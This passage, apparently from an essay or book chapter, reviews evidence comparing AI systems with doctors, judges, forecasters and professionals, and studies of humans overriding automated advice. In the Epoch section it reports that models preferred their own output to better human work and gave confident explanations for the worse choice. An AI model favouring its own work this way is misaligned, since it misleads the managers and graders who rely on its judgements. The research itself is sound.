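Cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which INTERNIST-1 struggled with in 1982, are still a standard test. Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview 143 recent ones, and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78%. But doctors write up these cases after the diagnosis is known, and they give the reader all the important findings at once.

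*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft test built from 304 cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient, after which the doctor or program being tested can ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the patient never had, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because the answer "not available" had been giving away that the test was off track.

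A second language model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the journal's on a five-point scale that doctors wrote. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Doctors who checked both models found 8 questionable replies among 508 from the Gatekeeper, none of which revealed the diagnosis. They also regraded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with five of the Judge's scores, four of which they thought were too strict.

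Microsoft's own entrant, MAI-DxO, has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first ranks the possible diagnoses, the second chooses tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests and the fifth checks for mistakes. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 was right in 79% of cases without the panel and 80% with it, but the panel cut the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to about $2,400.

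The comparison with doctors should use the results published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO scored 83% on the journal cases, while generalist doctors with reference materials scored 36%. Doctors without textbooks or internet search scored only 22%, according to a Korean news report, *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (Park, 2026). That difference matters because the 2025 test barred doctors from using search engines, textbooks and colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out. Access to references helped doctors considerably but still left them 47 percentage points behind MAI-DxO.

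The doctors still worked without colleagues, however. Park repeats an objection from the news site TechCrunch that in a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle cases this hard. A patient with a baffling illness is choosing between the machine and that team, and the 36% figure does not show how well the team would do.

The second set of cases, from American emergency admissions, is a fairer comparison for generalist doctors. MAI-DxO was right in 80% of these cases and the doctors in 47%. According to Begeek's *DxO* (2026), the system's results still depend heavily on the underlying model, and the panel adds little in emergency cases. The 33-point lead is therefore mainly evidence about the general-purpose model.

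### AMIE's typed consultations

Google's AMIE is a language model adapted for medical conversation. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) compares three studies in which AMIE and primary care doctors consulted with actors playing patients. The format comes from medical schools, which use it to examine trainees.

In the first study, 20 doctors and AMIE worked through 159 scenarios. Examination centres at medical schools in Canada and India had written most of them. Specialists graded the consultations without knowing which were AMIE's. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 78% of cases, compared with 66% for the doctors. In the second study, the actors could also send skin photographs, heart tracings and medical documents. AMIE's top three diagnoses included the right one in 80% of cases, compared with 68% for the doctors.

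The doctors had to type their questions and couldn't see or examine the patient. AMIE works only by text, but most of the doctors weren't used to working that way. The studies therefore compare AMIE with doctors in a text-chat service and probably understate what the same doctors could do in a consulting room.

### Choosing a treatment

Treatment decisions are harder to grade than diagnoses, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done on a different treatment. Researchers mostly grade treatment plans against expert opinion or published guidelines.

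Brodeur and colleagues reused the cases from two earlier experiments by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which doctors could consult the internet and medical references. The six diagnostic cases came from the collection that Eta Berner and colleagues had used to test the commercial programs of 1994. Nobody had published these cases, so a model couldn't have memorised the answers. The five treatment cases were based on real patients, and 25 expert doctors helped develop them and the marking scheme. The table gives median scores.

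| Task | Doctors with ordinary references | GPT-4 | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, six cases | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| Treatment, five cases | 34% | 42% | 89% |

GPT-4, from 2023, was well ahead of the doctors in diagnosis and only slightly ahead in choosing treatment. The newer model more than doubled GPT-4's treatment score. (Because there were so few cases, o1-preview's lead over the doctors in diagnosis could just about be chance. Its lead in treatment was too big for that.)

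The doctors' median score of 34% looks alarmingly low, but the marking may partly explain it. The scheme awards points for each thing the experts thought worth mentioning, which favours a model that writes at length over a busy doctor who leaves out what seems obvious. The doctors' marks also came from the earlier experiments, while two new graders marked o1-preview, so some of the difference could be due to how strict the graders were. Either problem could exaggerate the 55-point gap, though neither seems large enough to explain it.

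AMIE's third study tested treatment over several visits, using scenarios that followed British clinical guidelines. Specialists again did the grading and judged 95% of AMIE's first-visit plans appropriate, compared with 72% of those from 21 doctors. A model that recalls guidelines perfectly has an advantage in such a test. Such recall usually helps patients too, but the benefit is less clear when a patient has an unusual reason to want something else. Experts who weigh risks differently, as the clinicians asked about ovarian surgery did, would also write different marking schemes.

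A high score on medical knowledge isn't enough to show that a model gives safe treatment advice. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* also describes NOHARM, a test in which specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for 100 real patients whose family doctors had asked for advice. Of the 31 models tested in 2025, the worst made recommendations that could have caused severe harm in 22% of cases. Models that did better on knowledge tests tended to be safer, but the relationship was only moderate.

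### Forecasting

Forecasting tests avoid disputes over grading because events determine the correct answers. If the questions concern the future, no model can have seen the answers in its training text. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

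The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test with questions about politics, economics and other subjects. Its strongest human entrants are superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model (lower is better), after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each had answered. The comparison depends on this adjustment because the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024. The best models had already overtaken the typical member of the public.

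The institute projected that models would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range of December 2025 to January 2028. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the comparison, so the old gap is no reason to prefer a superforecaster now. Anyone choosing between them would need new scores for both on the same set of questions.

ForecastBench also makes it easy to check calibration, which tests of diagnostic skill often don't measure. A list that includes the right disease doesn't show whether the model was 90% or 20% sure of it, and a doctor deciding whether to operate needs to know which.

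### Deciding legal cases

No later event reveals whether a judge decided an appeal correctly, but experiments can show what influences the decision. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. The researchers varied whether a precedent favoured the defendant and whether the file portrayed him sympathetically. The precedent had no detectable effect. The portrayal had a large effect, though the judges never mentioned it in their written reasons.

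Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. Unlike the judges, the model followed the precedent and ignored the portrait, much as law students had done. Rewording the instructions did not make it decide more like the judges. In a later experiment, Posner and Saran used an invented car accident in which the main question was which state's law applied. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time, while 61 federal judges had done so about half the time.

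Anyone who thinks judges should apply the law as written will see these results as strong evidence for the model. The judges' inconsistency also fits the older findings on sentencing. But a judge who departs from a rule may be making a mistake or avoiding an unjust result, and the experiments can't show which. They can't settle Weizenbaum's objection either, since he had granted that a computer might reach correct verdicts. They do weaken one assumption behind it, that human judges decide on grounds people would accept if they knew them, because few people would openly defend deciding an appeal by how likeable the defendant seems.

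The researchers also settled the facts in advance in a written file, so no one had to decide which witness was telling the truth, as a trial judge often does.

### Professional advice and office work

Most questions that clients bring to lawyers and financial advisers have no single right answer. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 such tasks, which 182 professionals based on their own work or their clients' questions. The writer of each task also drew up 10 to 30 criteria for a good answer. A useful point earns up to 10 marks, and an error loses up to 10.

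An answer's score is the marks it earns, minus any penalties, divided by the total marks available. An answer that earns 16 of 20 marks but loses 8 for a serious error scores 8/20, or 0.4. OpenAI's o4-mini graded the answers. On a sample of 101 tasks, it agreed with human experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The best models scored 0.39 in finance and 0.37 in law on the harder half of the tasks, and about 0.5 on the full set. Common faults included wrong judgements about the law and correct conclusions with missing or unclear reasoning. Missing or unclear reasoning matters more for a lawyer who has to check the advice than for a client who follows it.

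These scores are poor evidence that professionals are better. Akyürek and colleagues chose the harder half by picking the tasks on which the tested models did worst, which partly explains the low scores. No professionals sat the test, and an expert answering somebody else's question might also miss half the marks. The models are also more than a year old. Newer benchmarks cover some of the same subjects. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields that include law and finance, but ranking models against each other doesn't show how they compare with professionals.

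The research group Epoch AI tested models more directly, on its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as graphic design and planning a research project, in which the model has to find the relevant background and use tools. The group judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026 the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

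By November newer models were available. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings.

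The models also preferred their own output to better human work. A manager who asks a model to choose between its draft and an employee's may therefore get the worse one, with a confident explanation of why it is better. This bias is also a reason for caution about tests in which one model marks another's work. The risk is greater for an essay or a research plan, where the grader has to decide what good work looks like, than for MAI-DxO's diagnoses, which the Judge only has to match to a known answer. Doctors also checked the Judge's marks.

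Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons why models do better on benchmarks than at work. Benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models for the benchmark. Two models with equal benchmark scores differed by 17 points on real tasks from one organisation, though those tasks can't represent every profession.

### What a prepared case leaves out

Somebody has to collect the evidence before a model can reason about it. At the first stage of the Boston test, a nurse chose what to write down. By the last stage, the text included the treating doctors' assessment and plan, so the model was building on doctors' judgement, as Einhorn's formula for Hodgkin's disease did.

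Tests in which the model asks for information come closer to practice, and models do well in them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* summarises a 2026 study by Dyke Ferber and colleagues in which an AI agent worked in a copy of a hospital's record system. On 311 past emergency cases, the agent reached the right diagnosis 88% of the time, compared with 78% for ten doctors, and requested more of the relevant procedures than they did. But the researchers generated the patients' replies from discharge summaries, which doctors write after they know what was wrong. Microsoft's Gatekeeper likewise gives accurate answers in medical language, whereas real patients forget things, misunderstand questions and sometimes lie.

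Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 members of the public short medical scenarios written by doctors. Language models that received the full text named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who described the scenario to the same models in their own words named one in fewer than 35%, partly because they left out important details. The models were from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but scores on the full text don't measure that.

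Readers of a prepared case also know that there is something to find. Every patient in the journal cases had a definite illness, usually a rare or puzzling one, so a program is not penalized for always suspecting rare diseases. Suppose such a program detects 83% of people with a rare disease and wrongly suspects it in 5% of everyone else. If 10 patients in 10,000 have the disease, the program finds about 8 of them and raises about 500 false alarms. Researchers can estimate the 83% from the journal cases, but not the 5%. Emergency cases are a better test, though patients ill enough to be admitted are still a selected group.

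The opposite mistake is to miss the one unusual case among many ordinary ones, as MYCIN did when it treated cholera as just another infection. General-purpose models have far more knowledge than MYCIN did, but changing a conclusion when a new fact doesn't fit is a separate skill. SCT-Bench tests this skill by adding a finding to a case and having the model judge how much more or less likely a diagnosis has become. A model that has mastered multiple-choice medical exams can still do badly on this benchmark.

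Finally, these tests measure only the model's answers, but a doctor also has to treat the patient. An expert commenting for the Science Media Centre said Brodeur's study left out team coordination and responsibility for patient outcomes, among other things. A doctor can change a treatment that is failing, and a good one learns from the mistake. The patient can ask the doctor to explain the decision or take a complaint further. None of the comparisons above followed patients whose care depended on the model's answer, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes the same point about MAI-DxO.

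Microsoft is preparing to test MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied the 76 emergency cases. Begeek reports that the researchers will compare MAI-DxO's recommendations with those of the hospital's doctors. That would test the system on evidence as it arrives from real patients, including those with nothing unusual wrong. A randomised trial, like the Swedish mammography trial, would be needed to find out whether the system helps more patients recover.

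## What happens when a person keeps the last word, 1983 to 2026

Most of the tests described so far compare a machine's answers with a person's. In practice, the machine's answer usually goes to a person who can act on it or override it. Lawmakers and hospitals often insist on this arrangement because they expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes, though psychologists already had reasons to doubt this in 1983.

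### Ironies of automation

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about people who supervise automatic controls in factories and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people the parts that nobody knows how to automate, mainly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both. Even a keen operator can't watch a screen closely for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An operator who rarely controls the plant by hand gets out of practice, and then has to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training.

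She also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has no obvious way of knowing which of the computer's decisions to reject.

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from early-warning satellites. The computer indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he later said he had thought the odds were about even. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He also knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the warnings.

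Petrov's reasoning resembles Meehl's broken-leg example, because he relied on a clear fact that the program did not use. Base rates also made a false alarm more likely than an attack. With invented figures, for example, if the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000 and the system raises a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000, an alarm is about 100 times as likely to be false as true. But one case, famous because Petrov was right, can't show that officers generally do better than warning systems.

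American crews also had the last word during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March the computer of a Patriot air-defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft did not answer the electronic request to identify itself, and the battery had poor communications with its headquarters. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Ten days later another Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. John Hawley, an army psychologist who studied the shootings, partly blamed operators' uncritical trust in the system, which their training had encouraged.

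Petrov had several minutes to decide and evidence that didn't come from the satellites. The Patriot crew had neither that much time nor a second source of evidence, so their right to override the computer did little to protect the Tornado.

### Following too much and too little

Automation bias means following a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in 1999 with students flying a simulated aircraft. Students without an automated aid responded to 97% of the events they were supposed to notice. Students with an aid responded to only 59% of the same events when the aid failed to point them out. When the aid recommended a wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments contradicted it and the experimenters had told them those instruments were always right.

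Wrong advice from a machine can mislead experts too. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggested grade was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats such findings as preliminary because they come from simulated reading.

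People can also trust a machine too little. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported experiments in which people could bet on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's, for example about how well business students would do. People who had watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were much less likely to bet on it, even if they had watched it do better than a person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion. They later found that people were far more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly.

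Seeing a machine succeed doesn't always make people more willing to follow its advice. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) asked members of the public to predict whether 50 defendants from the COMPAS data would reoffend, then showed them the prediction of a program that was right 68% of the time. The advice changed few answers. Participants followed the program more when they were paid to follow it, but not when they were paid for correct predictions or told after each case what the defendant had really done.

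Doctors may no longer care much where advice comes from. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which hospital doctors adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed an AI system or a specialist had written them. This is sensible only if advice from the two is about equally good.

### When an override helps

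How often a person should override a machine depends on how accurate each of them is and how well the person can tell which one is wrong. Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time in a choice between two answers, a person is right 75% of the time, and their errors are independent. Then both are right in 67.5% of cases, only the AI is right in 22.5%, only the person is right in 7.5%, and both are wrong in 2.5%.

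| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 67.5% | 22.5% |
| AI wrong | 7.5% | 2.5% |

If the person and the AI are both wrong about a two-way choice, they have given the same answer. They therefore disagree in only 30% of cases, and in those cases the AI is right three times as often as the person.

Let c be the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects, and v the share of its correct answers that the person reverses, both counted only within the disagreements. If the two agree, the person has no reason to override. Together they are right in

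67.5% + 22.5% × (1 − v) + 7.5% × c = 90% + 7.5% × c − 22.5% × v

of all cases. This is more than the AI's own 90% only if 7.5c is greater than 22.5v, or

c > 3v

The person therefore has to correct the AI's errors at more than three times the rate at which they reverse its correct answers. Someone who corrects 60% of the errors and reverses 10% of the correct answers raises accuracy to 92.3%. Someone who corrects 50% and reverses 25% clearly has some ability to tell good answers from bad ones, but lowers accuracy to 88.1%. Accuracy would fall to 75% if the person always insisted on their own answer, and rise to 97.5% if they always knew whom to believe.

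For an AI with accuracy a and a person with accuracy h, the break-even ratio of c to v is

[a / (1 − a)] ÷ [h / (1 − h)]

With the figures above, that ratio is 9 ÷ 3, or 3. If the AI improves to 99% accuracy and the person stays at 75%, the ratio rises to 33, and even perfect overriding would add only 0.75 percentage points. A supervisor whose overrides helped with one version of a program can therefore do harm with the next, even if the supervisor hasn't changed.

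The break-even ratio is also higher if the person and the AI tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose both are wrong in 7.5% of cases instead of 2.5%. The person is then right in only 2.5% of all cases where the AI is wrong, and wrong in 17.5% where it is right, so the ratio is 7. But the formula counts all errors equally, and the errors a person corrects may be worse than the ones they introduce, as a false report of a nuclear attack could be. If they are three times as bad, then with the original 2.5% overlap, a person breaks even by correcting the AI's wrong answers at the same rate as they reverse its right ones.

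Researchers can measure both rates by asking people for an answer before showing them the AI's. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, did this with 46 people who had to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart. When the AI had learned from data with too many dengue cases, people found it harder to judge when to follow it.

### What 106 experiments found

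*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

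People and AI together beat either alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better to begin with, but did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Two tasks from a single group of researchers show the difference. The AI was 73% accurate in both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
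| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. For the hotel reviews, if errors were independent, people had to correct the AI's mistakes at more than 2.2 times the rate at which they reversed its correct answers. They evidently didn't, and people who are right only 55% of the time on a two-way choice have little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI.

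The losses came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. When people and AI wrote or designed something together, the combination did slightly better than either alone, though chance could explain that gain. Most participants worked on artificial tasks under conditions unlike those in a hospital or court. The averages are therefore a poor guide to any particular workplace, but they do cast doubt on the idea that adding a person necessarily makes a system safer.

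Two popular remedies, showing how confident the AI was and explaining its answer, had no clear effect. Raees and Papangelis also found mixed results in their 22 experiments, where attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. One possible reason is that few experiments gave people a chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 106 experiments. Explanations were associated with better joint results when people learned the correct answer after each case, and with worse results when they didn't. An explanation can sound just as good when the answer is wrong, so people need to see outcomes to learn which explanations to believe. However, this comparison is between different studies, and the bail experiment with the public found no benefit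 from feedback.

### Judges who overrode a bail score

Some of the best evidence about professionals making real decisions comes from a large city in the eastern United States. Bail judges there received a simple points score for each defendant and a recommendation to release or detain, which they were free to ignore. Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

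A lenient judge might override the score just because she wants to release more people. To separate leniency from skill, the researchers compared each judge with a hypothetical court that released the same share of defendants, starting with those the score rated least risky. They compared how many of the released people missed court or were arrested again. As in the New York study, nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done, so the researchers estimated it from judges who had released similar people. The estimates require some extrapolation, but several methods of extrapolating gave similar results.

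On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the score would have, and nearly 70% would have done at least as well by choosing whom to override at random. Grove and Meehl had wanted this test in 1996. Most of these judges did not limit their overrides to cases where a fact missing from the score clearly changed the prediction.

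The other 10% of judges did better than the score. They had about the same politics and years of experience as their colleagues and overrode it about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and money, while the others gave more weight to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to whether a defendant lived out of state, which predicted little.

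Irrelevant events also affected the weaker judges. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail, these judges released fewer of the other defendants who came before them. Their release rate fell by as much as 12 percentage points two work periods later. The better judges showed no such reaction.

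Most judges decided from a written report, before a hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. The better judges' advantage must therefore have come largely from details already on paper. This suggests that a new score could use some of those details, just as the list of infection signs let new nurses use what experienced nurses had noticed. Until such a score exists, a court could do better by identifying the good judges from their records than by giving all 62 the same freedom.

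Judges also have reasons unrelated to accuracy to follow or reject a score. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied a place where judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases, perhaps because the judge could expect less blame if things went wrong. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their earlier behaviour, while defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

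### Doctors with an AI adviser

One of the medical trials used the same diagnostic cases on which GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Sánchez reports that those doctors scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that chance could easily produce. The doctors with GPT-4 had access to better answers than their own but mostly didn't use them, much like Goldberg's judges who saw the rule's answer. This may be partly because few of them gave the model the whole case at once.

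Results were better in Goh's second trial, on choosing treatment, where GPT-4 had only a small lead over doctors. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 43%, compared with 36% for those without it, and did about as well as the model alone.

A trial published in September 2026 gave similar results with a medically certified program. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes how 82 doctors at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases, first alone and then with help. Accuracy rose from 22% to 33% among those who consulted the AI program and from 23% to 35% among those who used ordinary search tools. The AI group took 94 seconds per case and the search group 206. Yesil Science warns that this just speeds up confident mistakes, but similar accuracy in less than half the time is a real benefit to a busy clinic. The trial doesn't show that the program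 gives a safer second opinion than a search engine.

Experience seems to protect doctors from bad advice in some settings. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which physicians' accuracy held steady when they saw wrong answers with fluent explanations, while other participants' accuracy fell by about 21%. Medical students deferred to the wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. In the mammogram experiment, however, even the most experienced radiologists lost much of their accuracy. Sánchez also cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors trained in how such models work. The tasks differ too much to say how far experience helps in general.

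Doctors may soon have a legal reason to defer to AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that a doctor who disagrees with an AI system is more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If wrongly following the AI is safer in court than wrongly overriding it, some doctors will follow it even when they have good evidence against it, which would weaken the check the hospital pays them to provide.

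### Learning which judge is better

Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan proved that a supervisor with no prejudice against machines can still fail to learn from experience how far to trust one. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* presents a mathematical model of a person who supervises a machine through a long series of similar decisions, such as whether patients need a biopsy.

The doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if she does the biopsy. Suppose the machine recommends one and she thinks it unnecessary. If she follows the machine, the lab result shows which of them was right. If she overrides it, she does no biopsy, and her opinion of the machine stays as it was. Because each patient matters, she does what seems best at the time and never orders a biopsy just to test the machine.

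A few early biopsies that find nothing can lower the doctor's trust in the machine, so she overrides it more often and sees fewer of the results that could restore her trust. De Véricourt and Gurkan showed that, under certain conditions, she never settles whether the machine is better than she is, and keeps using it and regularly overruling it however many patients she sees. Under other conditions, she may become convinced that the machine is better when it isn't. According to ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, what looks like algorithm aversion may result from this one-sided evidence.

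The theorem applies wherever only one of the choices reveals the truth. A bail judge is in the same position, because jailing a defendant hides whether they would have missed a court date. The remedy is to collect outcomes for cases that weren't selected by the supervisor's decisions, for instance by following up a random sample of the patients who had no biopsy.

But people may not learn even when they have the evidence. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half not very sensitive. For each one, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since recovery was equally likely in both groups.

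In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered either way, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the physicians rated from 0 to 100 how effective the drug was for each group.

| | First experiment: "high" label | First experiment: "low" label | Second experiment: "high" label | Second experiment: "low" label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
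| Share of patients given the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Physicians' rating of the drug | 69.5 | 51 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The physicians believed the labels, and in the second experiment they also believed that a useless drug worked. One-sided evidence explains part of this. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about 3 of the 30 "high" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. But one-sided evidence can't explain the last column, where the average physician treated about 11 patients and left 19 untreated, saw both groups recover equally often, and still rated the drug as moderately effective.

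Vinas and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to real clinics. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests, so trusting it was partly reasonable. A real doctor would also have the patient's history and more than two options. But following the labels when choosing whom to treat is easier to defend than rating the drug at 47 after watching it fail. The physicians' opinions of AI made no measurable difference in the first experiment, so choosing sceptical supervisors might not help.

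### Fading skill

The closest test of Bainbridge's prediction that supervisors would lose their skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could become cancer. AI programs can mark suspicious growths on the screen. Sánchez reports that in one randomised trial with 685 patients, such a program raised the share of examinations that found at least one precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%.

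A Polish study published in 2025 looked at how doctors performed without the same sort of help after it had been introduced. Before four centres introduced AI, their experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. A few months afterwards, they found them in only 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two periods, so a change in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain the drop.

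A Norwegian trial planned in advance found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 doctors and 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The figures are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
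|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI. After adjusting for differences between the patients, their later figure of 36.3% does not show a lasting improvement. The experienced doctors neither gained from the AI nor clearly lost anything. In terms of odds, a fall as large as the Polish one is just outside the range their results allow. But the two studies counted different growths, and 13 doctors are too few to rule out that some people lose skill and others don't.

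Learning with AI may help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better on measures of quality. The sample was very small, and the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports a more worrying effect. In three experiments with a classification task, people who had worked with a biased program kept making its mistakes after the researchers took it away.

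Some loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the AI were always available and doctors using it found more growths than before. The loss is harder to accept if doctors are there to catch what the AI misses, because that requires the skill they are losing.

### Dividing the cases

A machine can decide the cases where its confidence is high and leave the rest to a person, instead of advising on every case. Only 3 of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed divided the work in advance. In those, the person and machine together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

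Breast screening gives a better idea of what is possible. In 2022 Christian Leibig, of the company Vara, and colleagues simulated such a division on past German mammograms. Their program was less accurate than the average radiologist when it judged every scan. But when it decided only the scans it was most confident about, 63% of the total, and left the others to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher than the radiologist's alone and specificity 1 point higher. So a machine can deserve the last word on some cases even if it is the worse judge overall. (In the MASAI trial, by contrast, a radiologist still read every scan.)

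Suppose the AI that is right 90% of the time accurately gives its answer a 97% chance of being right in 800 of 1,000 cases and a 62% chance in the other 200. Alone, it gets 776 + 124 = 900 right. If the person who is right 75% of the time takes over the 200 doubtful cases and is just as accurate on them, the total rises to 776 + 150 = 926. The person improves the result by deciding only a fifth of the cases, without having to notice any of the AI's errors.

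The gain depends on how well the person does on the doubtful cases, which may be hard for people too. If the person gets 55% of them right, the total falls to 886, and the AI should have kept them. The AI should pass a case on only if the person is more likely to get that kind of case right. Hospitals that know their doctors' overall accuracy seldom know how accurate those doctors are on the cases that are hard for a particular program.

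Dividing cases between the machine and a person also requires better-calibrated probabilities than using the machine as an adviser does, especially near the top of the scale. If the AI's "97%" really means 90% at a new hospital, it makes 80 errors instead of 24 in those 800 cases, which no person checks. The probabilities must also distinguish between cases. A machine that is right 90% of the time and gives every answer a 90% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities can't be used to choose which cases to pass on. Probabilities that were accurate on familiar cases may also mean nothing on a new kind of case, where a learned model can be confidently wrong, like MYCIN with cholera.

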